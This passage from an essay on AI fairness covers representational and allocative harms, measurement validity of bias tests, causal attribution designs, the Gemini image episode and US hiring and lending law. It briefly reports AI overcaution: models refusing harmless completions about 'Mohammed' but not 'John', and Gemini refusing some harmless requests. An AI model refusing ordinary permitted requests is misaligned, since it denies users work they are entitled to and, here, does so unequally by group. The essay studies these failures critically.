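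Standing would also explain nothing if getting less were enough to prove that an institution discounted a group's interests, because the link between the harms would then be true by definition. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook ads with small budgets reached fewer women, probably because women cost more to reach. We would need other evidence to call this a failure of standing, such as evidence that Facebook knew about the gap and chose not to correct it.

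### Beyond balanced outputs

Developers who want to reduce representational harm often adjust how frequently a model produces certain outputs. They may aim for equal numbers of men and women in pictures of engineers, match a real-world proportion or delete offensive content. Kong describes four ways this can go wrong:

- **Swapping groups.** If a model draws shoplifters as poor South Asian women, replacing them with rich white men distorts the facts and doesn't improve how the model depicts South Asian women.
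- **Removing content.** Researchers found that language models refused, on safety grounds, to complete "Mohammed got into the plane to…" but readily had John fly to Hawaii.
- **Adding praise.** Constantly associating women with excellence may suggest that women who don't succeed have only themselves to blame.
- **Adding diversity without context.** Google's Gemini produced pictures of an Asian Nazi soldier and a Black woman as pope.

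The refusal is the most convincing of the four cases because only the name differed. The worry about praise is more speculative because it depends on what readers conclude. None of the four shows that balance is useless, and in Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments, balanced search results weakened people's assumption that someone in the job would be a man.

Kong would rather spread the work over the whole life of a system:

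1. **Collect data with the people concerned.** More than 400 people from at least 20 countries have contributed to Masakhane, a project to improve machine translation for African languages. Bad translation excludes these languages, and it can also cost someone a job if software garbles a résumé written in Igbo.
2. **Encourage developers and users to think critically.** In one study, a language model and paid online workers described how a planned system, such as a hiring algorithm, might hurt people. Developers said this alerted them to harms they would have missed.
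3. **Let users question the output.** A chatbot could show several possible answers, or where its sources disagree, instead of a single confident reply.
4. **Keep revising.** Companies should continue to ask for feedback after release, because some harms only appear in use.

Kong illustrates the approach with a lawsuit in which LGBTQ video-makers accused YouTube of flagging harmless videos as adult content because they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender". If so, the creators lost advertising income, and YouTube treated ordinary talk about their lives as obscene. Kong proposes involving queer people in labelling the training videos, which could reduce both harms because both come from the same mistake. The proposal is sensible, but Kong doesn't test it. The evidence for the other steps is also limited, since developers who notice more harms don't necessarily build less harmful systems.

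### Is an accurate depiction a just one?

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser argue that a false depiction is unjust only if it keeps people from taking part in society as peers. They therefore want to replace "representational fairness" with just recognition. They accept that inaccuracy can be a warning sign. In an example of Kong's, image software that mistakes South Asian wedding clothes for chain mail treats Western weddings as the norm. Much research on how language models depict cultures aims for accuracy, as Gemini's historical blunders might suggest developers should. Researchers survey a group's members, train a model to match their answers and then measure how closely it does so. Engelmann and Susser give three arguments against using accuracy as the standard.

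Engelmann and Susser first argue that accurate depictions can sustain a hierarchy, a difficulty that also arises with image searches for "CEO". They cite Safiya Noble, who reported in 2013 that searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women, roughly as in the American workforce. They see a case for showing a higher proportion of female doctors than the workforce has. They acknowledge that this could make a system less reliable and less trusted, and they leave the choice to be made collectively.

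The choice is easier if developers consider what the user wants. Someone who wants a picture of a doctor for a school poster isn't asking how many doctors are women, so a model can vary the doctor's gender. A picture of America's Founding Fathers depicts real people, so Gemini made a mistake when it showed one as Indigenous. Image search results for a profession are harder, because people may treat them both as illustrations and as evidence of who works in it.

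The second argument is that nobody has a clear right to say what represents a group accurately. A company can consult the group's members, but it usually chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and whether to act on the answers.

The third is that groups have no fixed boundaries. They overlap and change, and their members disagree. The usual methods of training on human ratings combine these disagreements into a single target. Suppose half of a community's raters give a picture of a wedding 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1, while everyone gives another picture 3. Both pictures average 3, so the average hides the disagreement about the first. A model trained this way may present one version of a culture as the official one, and members who live differently may feel pressure to conform.

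Replacing accuracy with parity doesn't solve the problems of authority and boundaries. Somebody still has to judge whether a depiction lowers a group's standing, and the group's members may disagree, as speakers of African American English did about an assistant that used their dialect. But parity has an advantage over accuracy because it applies within groups as well as between them. Suppose a survey finds that most members of a religious community think women should not speak at meetings. A chatbot playing a member of that community could advise a young woman to keep quiet. The advice would accurately reflect the survey but violate parity, which rules out practices that subordinate some members of a group to others.

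Engelmann and Susser also address poor quality of service, which researchers have found hard to classify. They suggest that it can be both injustices at once, because it restricts access to a valuable technology and reproduces a group's low standing. How serious each is depends on the service. A smart speaker that misinterprets a request for music does its owner little harm, but a bank whose automated phone line can't recognize speech in some accents may keep customers from their money, and it treats them as people it didn't expect to serve.

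### Causes in society and effects on the self

Some injustices lie outside a system's outputs. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have pushed up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to raise the rent. Under public pressure, the company offers cheap loans through an algorithm that satisfies equality of opportunity, and Mandy gets the maximum amount. The company boasts of its commitment to social justice, but she still can't afford the rents and will probably end up deep in debt.

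Young called this kind of situation *structural injustice*, in which many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and together expose some groups to domination or deprivation. The loan software neither stereotyped Mandy nor withheld anything from her, so an audit for representational and allocative harms could pass it. A system can therefore satisfy a fairness metric while its owner's other activities keep the people it serves poor. Fair lending still matters, since a biased lender could add to Mandy's troubles.

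Waelen and Wieczorek (2022), in *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, look instead at how biased systems affect a person's sense of self. They use Honneth's theory, in which people need three kinds of recognition. Through love, others take their needs seriously, which gives them self-confidence. Through rights, others acknowledge their ability to make their own decisions, which supports self-respect. Through solidarity, others value what they contribute to society, which supports self-esteem.

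Waelen and Wieczorek apply this to commercial face-analysis tools that misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In their view, such tools treat women as second-rate users and neglect their needs. In *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology*, Waelen (2022) makes a similar argument about software that classifies people in ways that conflict with their own sense of identity. Waelen and Wieczorek also count lower credit limits for women, biased hiring software and unequal delivery of job ads as misrecognition.

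This approach brings both harms under one idea, but only by treating lost jobs and credit as failures of recognition, the reduction Fraser rejected. It also depends on psychology, which Fraser saw as a weakness in Honneth's theory. Waelen and Wieczorek concede that it is a strong claim that such systems damage women's self-esteem, and they call for research to test it. The studies they cite are about Instagram and fitness trackers, which affect people in other ways, such as by encouraging them to compare themselves with others.

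### One standard or a list of two?

Kong's framework has two principles, which Kong considers equally fundamental. Distributive equality explains why allocative harms are wrong, and relational equality explains why representational harms are wrong. Critics might say that relational equality is enough, but Kong replies that people who rely on one principle tend to neglect whatever it explains less well, as Marxists did when they treated racism and sexism as by-products of class. This is a good reason to check for both harms, but it doesn't show that one principle can't explain both.

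Anderson seems to think that a standard of equal standing could cover both harms. In her SSRC essay, she calls distributive inequality "one form of inequality of standing", because businesses attend more to the interests of people with more money to spend. Kong's analysis describes the reverse effect, in which low standing leads to an unequal allocation. If both are right, each inequality can help to sustain the other, although neither author measures how strongly.

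Cases that Anderson and Kong set aside provide a better argument for keeping a separate principle of distribution. Anderson imagines an employer who unconsciously favours an applicant for wearing the employer's favourite colour. Kong mentions an insurance model that wrongly predicts more costly accidents for drivers of red cars. Neither mistake creates a hierarchy between social groups, so relational equality does not cover them. But the rejected applicant and the overcharged driver still have fair complaints about what they got.

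Participatory parity integrates the harms more fully, because it judges both by whether people can take part in social life as peers. Resources and equal respect are each necessary for this, but they can conflict. Suppose a job platform can put a badge on disabled applicants' profiles. The badge raises the number of them hired each year from 120 to 200, but it also leads employers to assume that they are less able. Disabled applicants gain resources and lose respect, and participatory parity provides no way to weigh the gain against the loss. Kong's two principles don't resolve the conflict either, because they are equally fundamental.

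In her 1996 Tanner Lectures at Stanford, Fraser recommends looking for reforms that improve people's resources as well as their standing. The platform might drop the badge and make its hiring process accessible, which could get more disabled people hired without marking them out. If no such option exists, her advice doesn't settle what the platform should do, because she opposes both reforms that stigmatise people and forms of recognition that leave them much worse off.

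### What is left for an engineer to do

Engelmann and Susser adopt Fraser's view that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method". No objective sign can show that a society has reached parity, because people can always dispute what the sign means. People have to argue in public about whether an arrangement keeps some of them from participating as equals, and whether a proposed remedy would create new injustices.

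The standard seems circular, because a fair public argument already requires the participants to be peers. Fraser admits this in the Tanner Lectures but denies that it is a serious problem, because taking part in a practice is different from criticizing it. Blind people who can't use a hiring test can still testify about it. But groups that institutions ignore may also be heard less in public debate. Anderson points out that people have long discounted women's reports of sexual harassment, and that before anyone had developed the concept, victims struggled to make others understand what was wrong. A debate about AI could overlook new harms in the same way.

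Engineers can still supply evidence for the debate. Fraser describes misrecognition as a matter of "publicly verifiable impediments", and engineers can measure many of these, for example by counting the blind applicants who are unable to finish a test. The count doesn't establish whether there is an injustice or what kind it is. The review *Measuring What Matters* found that researchers often use similar measures of unequal outcomes and errors for both types of harm, so it had to classify the measures by how each paper framed them.

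Some decisions, such as removing the gorilla label, need no debate, and an engineer can make them immediately. Other decisions can't wait for a debate to finish, because any model that draws doctors will draw some proportion of them as women while people are still debating what that proportion should be. Engelmann and Susser don't want engineers to settle such questions in private, but they don't describe who should settle them or how the result would bind a company. Until such a process exists, a developer could publish the default and the reasons for it, report how it affects different groups, and make it easy to change.

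Kasirzadeh divides the rest of the work using Young's account of responsibility, in which people's duty to change an unjust structure depends on their power, privilege, interest in changing it and ability to act together. An engineer who chooses a fairness metric should ask whether it distracts from a larger problem, and may be able to press the employer through a union. In Mandy's city, the engineer could warn that the loans will leave people in debt, but the company and the city council would have to act on housing.

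## Why is it hard to measure and remedy both harms together?

An engineer can count the blind applicants who are unable to finish a test, but much of the other evidence needed to debate a group's standing is harder to get. A score named for a harm may measure something else. A group's standing changes slowly and for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much one system contributed. Remedying one harm can also cause another.

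### Does a score measure the harm it names?

Researchers cannot observe prejudice or social standing directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such things *unobservable constructs*. Researchers have to infer them from something they can observe, and every inference relies on assumptions. If they use income to measure socioeconomic status, for example, a wealthy artist who earns little gets too low a score.

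Social scientists ask whether a measure is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite software that rated teachers by their pupils' test results and gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A valid measure measures what its users think it measures. It should cover the important parts of the concept, agree with other sound measures of it, and not mainly track something else. Validity is a matter of degree, so no single check can establish it.

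Measures of allocation face this problem too. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Many of these models predict which patients will cost the most, on the assumption that those patients need the most care. In the past, Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Places on a programme are easy to count, but an auditor must also know who needs them to judge whether their distribution is unfair. An auditor who also used cost to measure need could have missed the unfairness.

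There is no settled method for measuring representational harms. Katzman and colleagues sorted the ways researchers measure fairness in image tagging into five approaches and matched them with four harms: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying. The table gives some of their examples for two of these harms.

| Approach | Stereotyping | Erasing |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidence:** does a problematic tag occur at all? | The available tags include "boyish" and "girly" | The available tags include "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
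| **Distribution:** how often does each group get a tag? | Pictures of men get more tags about professions | Dishes from richer countries get specific names, while others are just "food" |
| **Performance:** how accurate are the tags for each group? | "Doctor" is more accurate for men | Everyday objects from richer countries get more accurate tags |
| **Perturbation:** do the tags change when one detail does? | Similar portraits of male and female politicians get different tags | Adding an assistive device to a picture removes the tag "person" |
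| **Internals:** what does the model rely on? | The model focuses on a truck when it wrongly tags someone as a man | The model ignores wheelchair users when it applies the tag "people" |

Each approach can measure all four harms but can miss something that another would find. A search for words like "girly" would not detect a tagger that describes men by their jobs and women by their looks. Readers also can't tell from the method which harm a researcher meant to measure. If a tagger recognises male doctors more accurately than female ones, the gap could be evidence of stereotyping, poor service to women, or both. Katzman and colleagues therefore recommend stating the harm explicitly and measuring it in several ways.

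Corvi and colleagues try to make the harms easier to identify by defining them through what a sentence does:

- **Stereotyping** presents a group's members as alike and different from other people, and treats the supposed trait as a sign of real membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine".
- **Demeaning** lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of who belongs. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" does this.
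- **Erasing** denies differences that matter socially, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

These definitions give people who label a chatbot's outputs something more precise to look for than offensiveness. They also cover flattering stereotypes, which a search for insults would miss. But they apply to individual outputs, while some stereotypes appear only in a pattern, such as a thousand stories about male engineers and none about female engineers, each harmless on its own. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address differences in distribution or performance.

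In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that a representational harm is a damaging change in how people think or feel, and that most definitions instead describe behaviour that may be evidence of one. For example, a borrower might get a loan but think less of herself because software wrongly classified her as a credit risk. To measure such changes, Chien and Danks suggest existing psychological questionnaires, including scales for stress and social anxiety. In their case study, someone asks ChatGPT about famous footballers, and the answers associate football stars with men. A researcher could use a four-question scale to test whether the conversation made a user feel less competent.

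Measuring how a conversation changes a user's thinking would be difficult outside a laboratory. The researcher needs a score from before the conversation, but can't know in advance which of many possible harms to ask about. Frequent surveys would annoy users, and the people who answered might not be typical. Chien and Danks expect that researchers will often have to infer changes in thought from changes in behaviour.

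The two accounts can give different results for the same output. Suppose a chatbot insults bisexual people and its only reader dismisses the insult. Corvi and colleagues would count the output as a representational harm because it repeats a harmful hierarchy. Chien and Danks would look for a change in the reader and might find none. The two teams would be measuring different things, so neither result would be a measurement error.

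### What existing tests measure

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 language models on 56 published tests to examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. One bias test, BBQ, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that associates strength with men may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

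Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and penalises them for answering "yes" at different rates for different groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore get a worse score. Desai and colleagues also found that rankings for race and gender bias on the same test agreed more than rankings for one kind of bias on different tests, so a test's design seemed to affect the rankings more than whether it concerned race or gender. Because "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together, they don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

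An inaccurate measure can even mislead people about whether a problem is shrinking. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators for pictures of people in ordinary jobs, without mentioning looks. Software trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness gave the lowest scores to the faces generated for "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian". To check whether the software simply rated Black faces lower, they also ran it on photographs of real people. On their main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures, so the software's own bias couldn't explain the whole gap in the generated pictures.

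The software was less reliable at tracking change over time. It measured the gap in attractiveness between real people and the faces generated by Midjourney, an image generator, and found that the gap shrank from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36 over three successive versions. Human raters saw the gap grow, from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. A developer who relied on the software would therefore have reported progress that the raters didn't see.

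Many practitioners distrust published measures for similar reasons. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose work included testing language systems for these harms. All 12 had decided against using at least one public measure, and no more than two of them used the same measure. One participant found that many examples in a data set for detecting gender bias merely mentioned gender. Half of the participants were uncomfortable using any public test, because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Several wrote their own tests because the public ones didn't fit their products, such as a workplace chatbot.

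Even a valid score may not help someone decide what to do. One participant asked about scores, "when will this number become problematic?" Another's company wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, but it was unclear how to choose them from a large public test. Some participants put off measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. Participants also had less incentive to measure representational harms than other harms, such as quality-of-service harms. Harvey and colleagues recommend that researchers define each harm before designing a test, explain what different scores mean, and make the test easy to adapt.

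The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners, which led to only one interview. People frustrated with public measures may also have been more willing to talk.

A company that wants to measure both harms needs valid evidence of each. A stereotype score can't replace a test of decisions, because Abdullah X found that a model may express a stereotype when asked without using it in a decision. Averaging the two scores could also hide a serious failure on one.

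### How much did one system contribute?

A bank can compare its approval rates for men and women as soon as it makes its lending decisions. It may not know for years whether its predictions about the borrowers were right, but each decision has a date, a decision-maker and a record. A belief that women make poor engineers has none of these, since someone may pick it up over decades from parents, colleagues, films and search results, and then pass it on to people who never encountered those sources.

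Chien and Danks warn that measuring psychological harm directly could take years or decades, and that tracing a harm to one conversation becomes much harder over time. They suggest learning from research on films and online courses, where researchers have had to estimate how particular material affects people who encounter many other influences.

A researcher can attribute part of a change in a group's standing to one system only by estimating what would have happened without that system. This estimate requires a record of who saw which outputs, a similar set of people who didn't see them, and the same valid measure of beliefs before and after exposure. Connecting the change to allocation also requires knowing what these people later decided about real jobs or loans, and studying the whole feedback loop requires following those decisions into the data for the next model.

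Randomly assigning who sees an output is the clearest way to show that it changes people's judgements. Alvero and colleagues did this with 570 American adults who rated candidates for an imaginary job. Some participants saw eight profiles with AI-generated faces, while others saw the same profiles with ordinary or retouched photographs. All participants also rated the same 12 realistic candidates, who were mixed in with the eight profiles and shown with photographs of real people. Those who had seen AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of these 12 candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

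People were randomly assigned the faces they saw, so the exposure probably caused the difference. It is less clear which feature of the faces mattered. The researchers had chosen very attractive ones, which also differed from the photographs in polish and in the mix of people they showed. The result concerns all the real candidates together, so it doesn't show that one social group lost out to another. The experiment also took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the effect lasts long enough to change a group's standing.

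A *staggered rollout* could test a system in ordinary use. A company introduces it in some places before others, and researchers compare the changes. Suppose a job site adds AI-written summaries of candidates in 20 randomly chosen cities and waits a year before adding them in 20 more. Women's share of interviews falls from 40% to 35% in the first cities and from 40% to 38% in the rest. These numbers are invented. The calculation is

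(35 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −3,

so the summaries account for a fall of three percentage points, and the other two points have causes that affected all the cities. This assumes that the cities would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more plausible if chance decides the order.

The design works less well for a public chatbot, because people in the second group of cities can see its outputs online. If their beliefs change too, the comparison underestimates the effect. The comparison also ends when the delay does, because every city then has the summaries. A year may be too short for a change in standing.

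A *long panel*, which follows the same people for many years, can detect slow changes. But people choose which systems they use, and someone who already thinks that women make poor engineers may look for material that agrees, so a correlation between exposure and belief would not show which came first. Some people will also drop out, and recording participants' conversations raises privacy problems. Researchers could improve a panel by randomly giving some members a different version of a system for several months and then continuing to follow everyone. Corvi and colleagues similarly say that measuring one effect of software, a decline in people's ability to take part in public debate, probably requires studies of behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

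To separate the two harms, a study would have to vary both. Suppose a large employer uses software that ranks applicants and also writes descriptions of them for recruiters. It randomly assigns its branches to four versions and records the gap between men's and women's hiring rates after a year. The invented results, in percentage points, are:

| | Usual ranking | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
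| **Usual descriptions** | 10 | 6 |
| **Corrected descriptions** | 8 | 3 |

Correcting the descriptions narrows the gap by two points if the ranking stays the same, but by three if the firm has also corrected the ranking. The effect of the descriptions depends on the ranking, so no single number measures their share of the gap. This is a general problem with dividing responsibility between interacting causes, and more data would not solve it.

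The same trial could test the rest of the loop if the firm retrained each version only on records from the branches that used it. Researchers could then see whether more equal hiring led to less stereotyped descriptions in the next model. This would be expensive, and the number of branches would limit its precision more than the number of applicants. The firm also shouldn't keep using software it knows to be unfair just to complete an experiment. Comparing several corrections would be more defensible when nobody yet knows which works best.

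### When one remedy gets in the way of another

Katzman and colleagues describe conflicts even between remedies for different representational harms. Developers of a photo tagger can delete tags such as "man" and "woman" to avoid treating gender as visible and fixed. But to avoid erasing a group, they need to include tags for it and apply them correctly. Filters can create the same conflict. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

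The right choice depends partly on who will use the system. A social media company may decide it can do without tags that are likely to insult people. A blind person who relies on tags to know what a picture shows loses more when the software leaves out people's identities. Developers of a tool for blind users might therefore accept some wrong tags to avoid leaving out anyone's identity.

A remedy for allocative harm that hides identity can also conflict with recognition. Karvonen and Marks found that neutralising the patterns that tracked race and gender inside language models made the models' simulated interview decisions much more equal. But suppose an applicant has run a professional network for Black engineers. If software deletes every sign of race from her résumé, it may also delete her experience of leading an organisation. According to Corvi and colleagues, demands that a group be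 treated no differently can erase it. A blind applicant may need the employer to know she is blind so that it can provide a test she can take.

An employer can partly avoid this conflict by using the same information differently at different stages. It could withhold race and disability from the software that ranks applicants but share them with staff who arrange accessible tests or check for unequal selection. Applicants would have to trust the employer to keep the two uses separate. Hiding identity from the software also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since Keita and colleagues found that gendered wording could change a salary estimate even when the name stayed the same.

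Removing a negative association can also cause material harm. Chien and Danks give the example of a model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. The association may be accurate in the current economy, and a government could use it to expand access to credit. If a lender deleted it, some people might get loans without the support they need to repay them. This hypothetical example doesn't justify rejecting every applicant with little education, but it shows that removing a negative depiction doesn't necessarily improve how credit is allocated.

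### Gemini's pictures of people

Changing how a model depicts people can conflict with accuracy. In a well-known case from February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" because the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures. One user asked for a German soldier in 1943 and got a racially diverse set of pictures.

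Google had been trying to prevent a representational harm. It explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that people who ask for football players, or someone walking a dog, probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that when someone specifies the race of a teacher or a vet, Gemini should show what they asked for.

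A request for "a doctor" has many accurate answers, so variety and accuracy don't always conflict. The mistake in this episode was to apply the same rule to requests about particular people or periods. The result could also be a representational harm, because depicting the German army of 1943 as racially mixed obscures the racism of the regime it fought for. Katzman and colleagues describe a similar erasure, in which software tags an image of a suffragette march only as "people", "walking" and "street".

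*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured how often this happens when a prompt asks for more diversity in historical pictures. In the tests on race, diversity increased in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, so the pictures became both more diverse and less accurate in about 35% of all cases. The conflict is most likely with historical subjects, so this figure doesn't apply to everyday requests. The paper proposes adding relevant facts to the instructions, so that the model has some basis for deciding when to vary people's race or gender.

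Google began to restore the feature six months later, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (August 28, 2024). It first offered the new version, based on a model called Imagen 3, to some paying users in English. According to NBC LA, a Google director said the company had made technical improvements, written clearer principles for the product and improved its tests. The tests included red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

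OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports separate results on variety and historical accuracy for GPT-4o's image generator and an older one, DALL·E 3. For open requests such as "a doctor", the share of men fell from 86% with DALL·E 3 to 79% with GPT-4o, and the share of people classified as white fell from 90% to 67%. For requests where OpenAI expected a particular answer, such as the Founding Fathers, the share of pictures with the expected characteristics rose from 92% to 97%. The newer system did better on both, which suggests that developers can reduce the conflict by treating the two kinds of request differently.

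Those averages can hide stereotypes, since a model that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman could still seem balanced. OpenAI also ran each open request 20 times and counted how many requests produced both men and women. For pictures of one person, only 46% did, so more than half of the requests produced a single gender every time. OpenAI says that its figures don't imply one correct balance, and that users can specify what they want.

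A model could also pass the accuracy test by drawing a demeaning caricature. One of the test's requests is for "a stereotypical Indian person", and a model passes if the person's characteristics match the expected ones.

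## Do laws and audits treat the two harms together?

Discrimination laws mostly concern decisions about jobs, credit and housing, so they cover allocative harms much better than representational ones. They apply to a depiction mainly when it comes with an offer of one of these things. In the United States, for example, the Fair Housing Act forbids adverts that state a preference for tenants of one race, regardless of who rents the flat. It doesn't apply to a search engine that shows doctors as men. Google changed how Gemini draws people after public complaints, and no discrimination law had required the change.

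### New York's impact ratio

In American law, *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that looks neutral excludes more of one group without a good enough reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that comparing the rates at which a model selects each group resembles a test for disparate impact.

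New York City has made this comparison compulsory for some hiring and promotion software. Under its Local Law 144, an employer can't use the software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main figure:

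impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

If the software puts forward 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it may face a claim under other laws.

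Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In the city's worked example, the ratio is 0.979 for women but 0.789 for Native American women. Only 17 Native American women applied, and seven were selected. If the software had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because one selection can change a small group's ratio this much, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the auditor must still report its selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

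When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if the employer has ten vacancies and the ten highest scores all belong to men.

The city's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and women have a ratio of 0.82. The auditor doesn't have to ask what the employer means by culture fit or whether the idea is a stereotype. The required calculations leave out disability, so they would not reveal that blind applicants can't finish a test. They also exclude people who never saw the job advertised.

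Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a harm that equal selection rates can't reveal. Some employers make applicants record video answers for software to judge, or play games such as inflating a virtual balloon. Narayanan argues that performing for a machine demeans applicants, and that there is little evidence the scores predict job performance. When journalists added a bookshelf to the background of one video, the software gave it a much higher score. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. An audit of one tool can't detect this difference between jobs, because everyone the tool assesses gets the same treatment.

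### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. The housing department responded in January 2026 by proposing to remove its disparate impact rules (Harrold, *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The education and health departments have since dropped it too (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026; KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

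For credit, the change took effect on July 21, 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rule and narrowed a ban on discouraging applicants (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The ban had covered adverts and other statements that might put people off applying because of their race or sex, but it now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The same rule change therefore weakened protections against both unequal lending and demeaning messages. Two organisations sued over the changes in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

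Agencies can change their own rules and priorities, but they can't repeal an act of Congress. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue employers on that basis. They may find it harder to get evidence, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end its 1966 requirement that larger companies report the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

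The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had justified the plan partly by a representational harm, saying that the reports "may promote racial stereotyping at work" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Critics replied that without the reports the agency would lose an important way to find discrimination. Counting people by race may make race more prominent, but it is necessary for comparing groups' shares of jobs. The decision could also complicate New York's audits, because the city defines its categories as those employers must report to the EEOC.

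The government set a standard for depictions while it withdrew from disparate impact. A July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini had done. The order applies to what the government buys, not to what companies may sell to the public. It treats accuracy as the main test of a depiction, so it offers little protection against pictures that match current statistics but still reinforce a group's low standing.

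### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further than New York's audits by requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued in a press release (Justice Department, 2026) that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparities but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. A federal magistrate judge then paused enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

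On May 14, Colorado's governor signed a law that replaces the Colorado AI Act and drops its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law applies from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case could delay it. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the state's attorney general has said that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

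The new law gives rights to individuals and doesn't require comparisons between groups. If software materially influences a decision to reject someone for a job or loan, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then correct mistaken data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. These rights would help a blind applicant who wants to reach a human recruiter, but a woman can't tell from her own rejection that the software rejects women more often than men. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply.

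The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also excludes advertising, search and content moderation from the decisions it covers. The arrest adverts, the image searches for "CEO" and the YouTube videos flagged as obscene come from these three settings. The law does not cover software that only summarises information for a human reviewer, unless it produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This could exclude a tool that describes female applicants as "understanding" and male ones as "technical", even though such wording changed the salaries that models suggested for identical careers.

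### The European Union's two timetables

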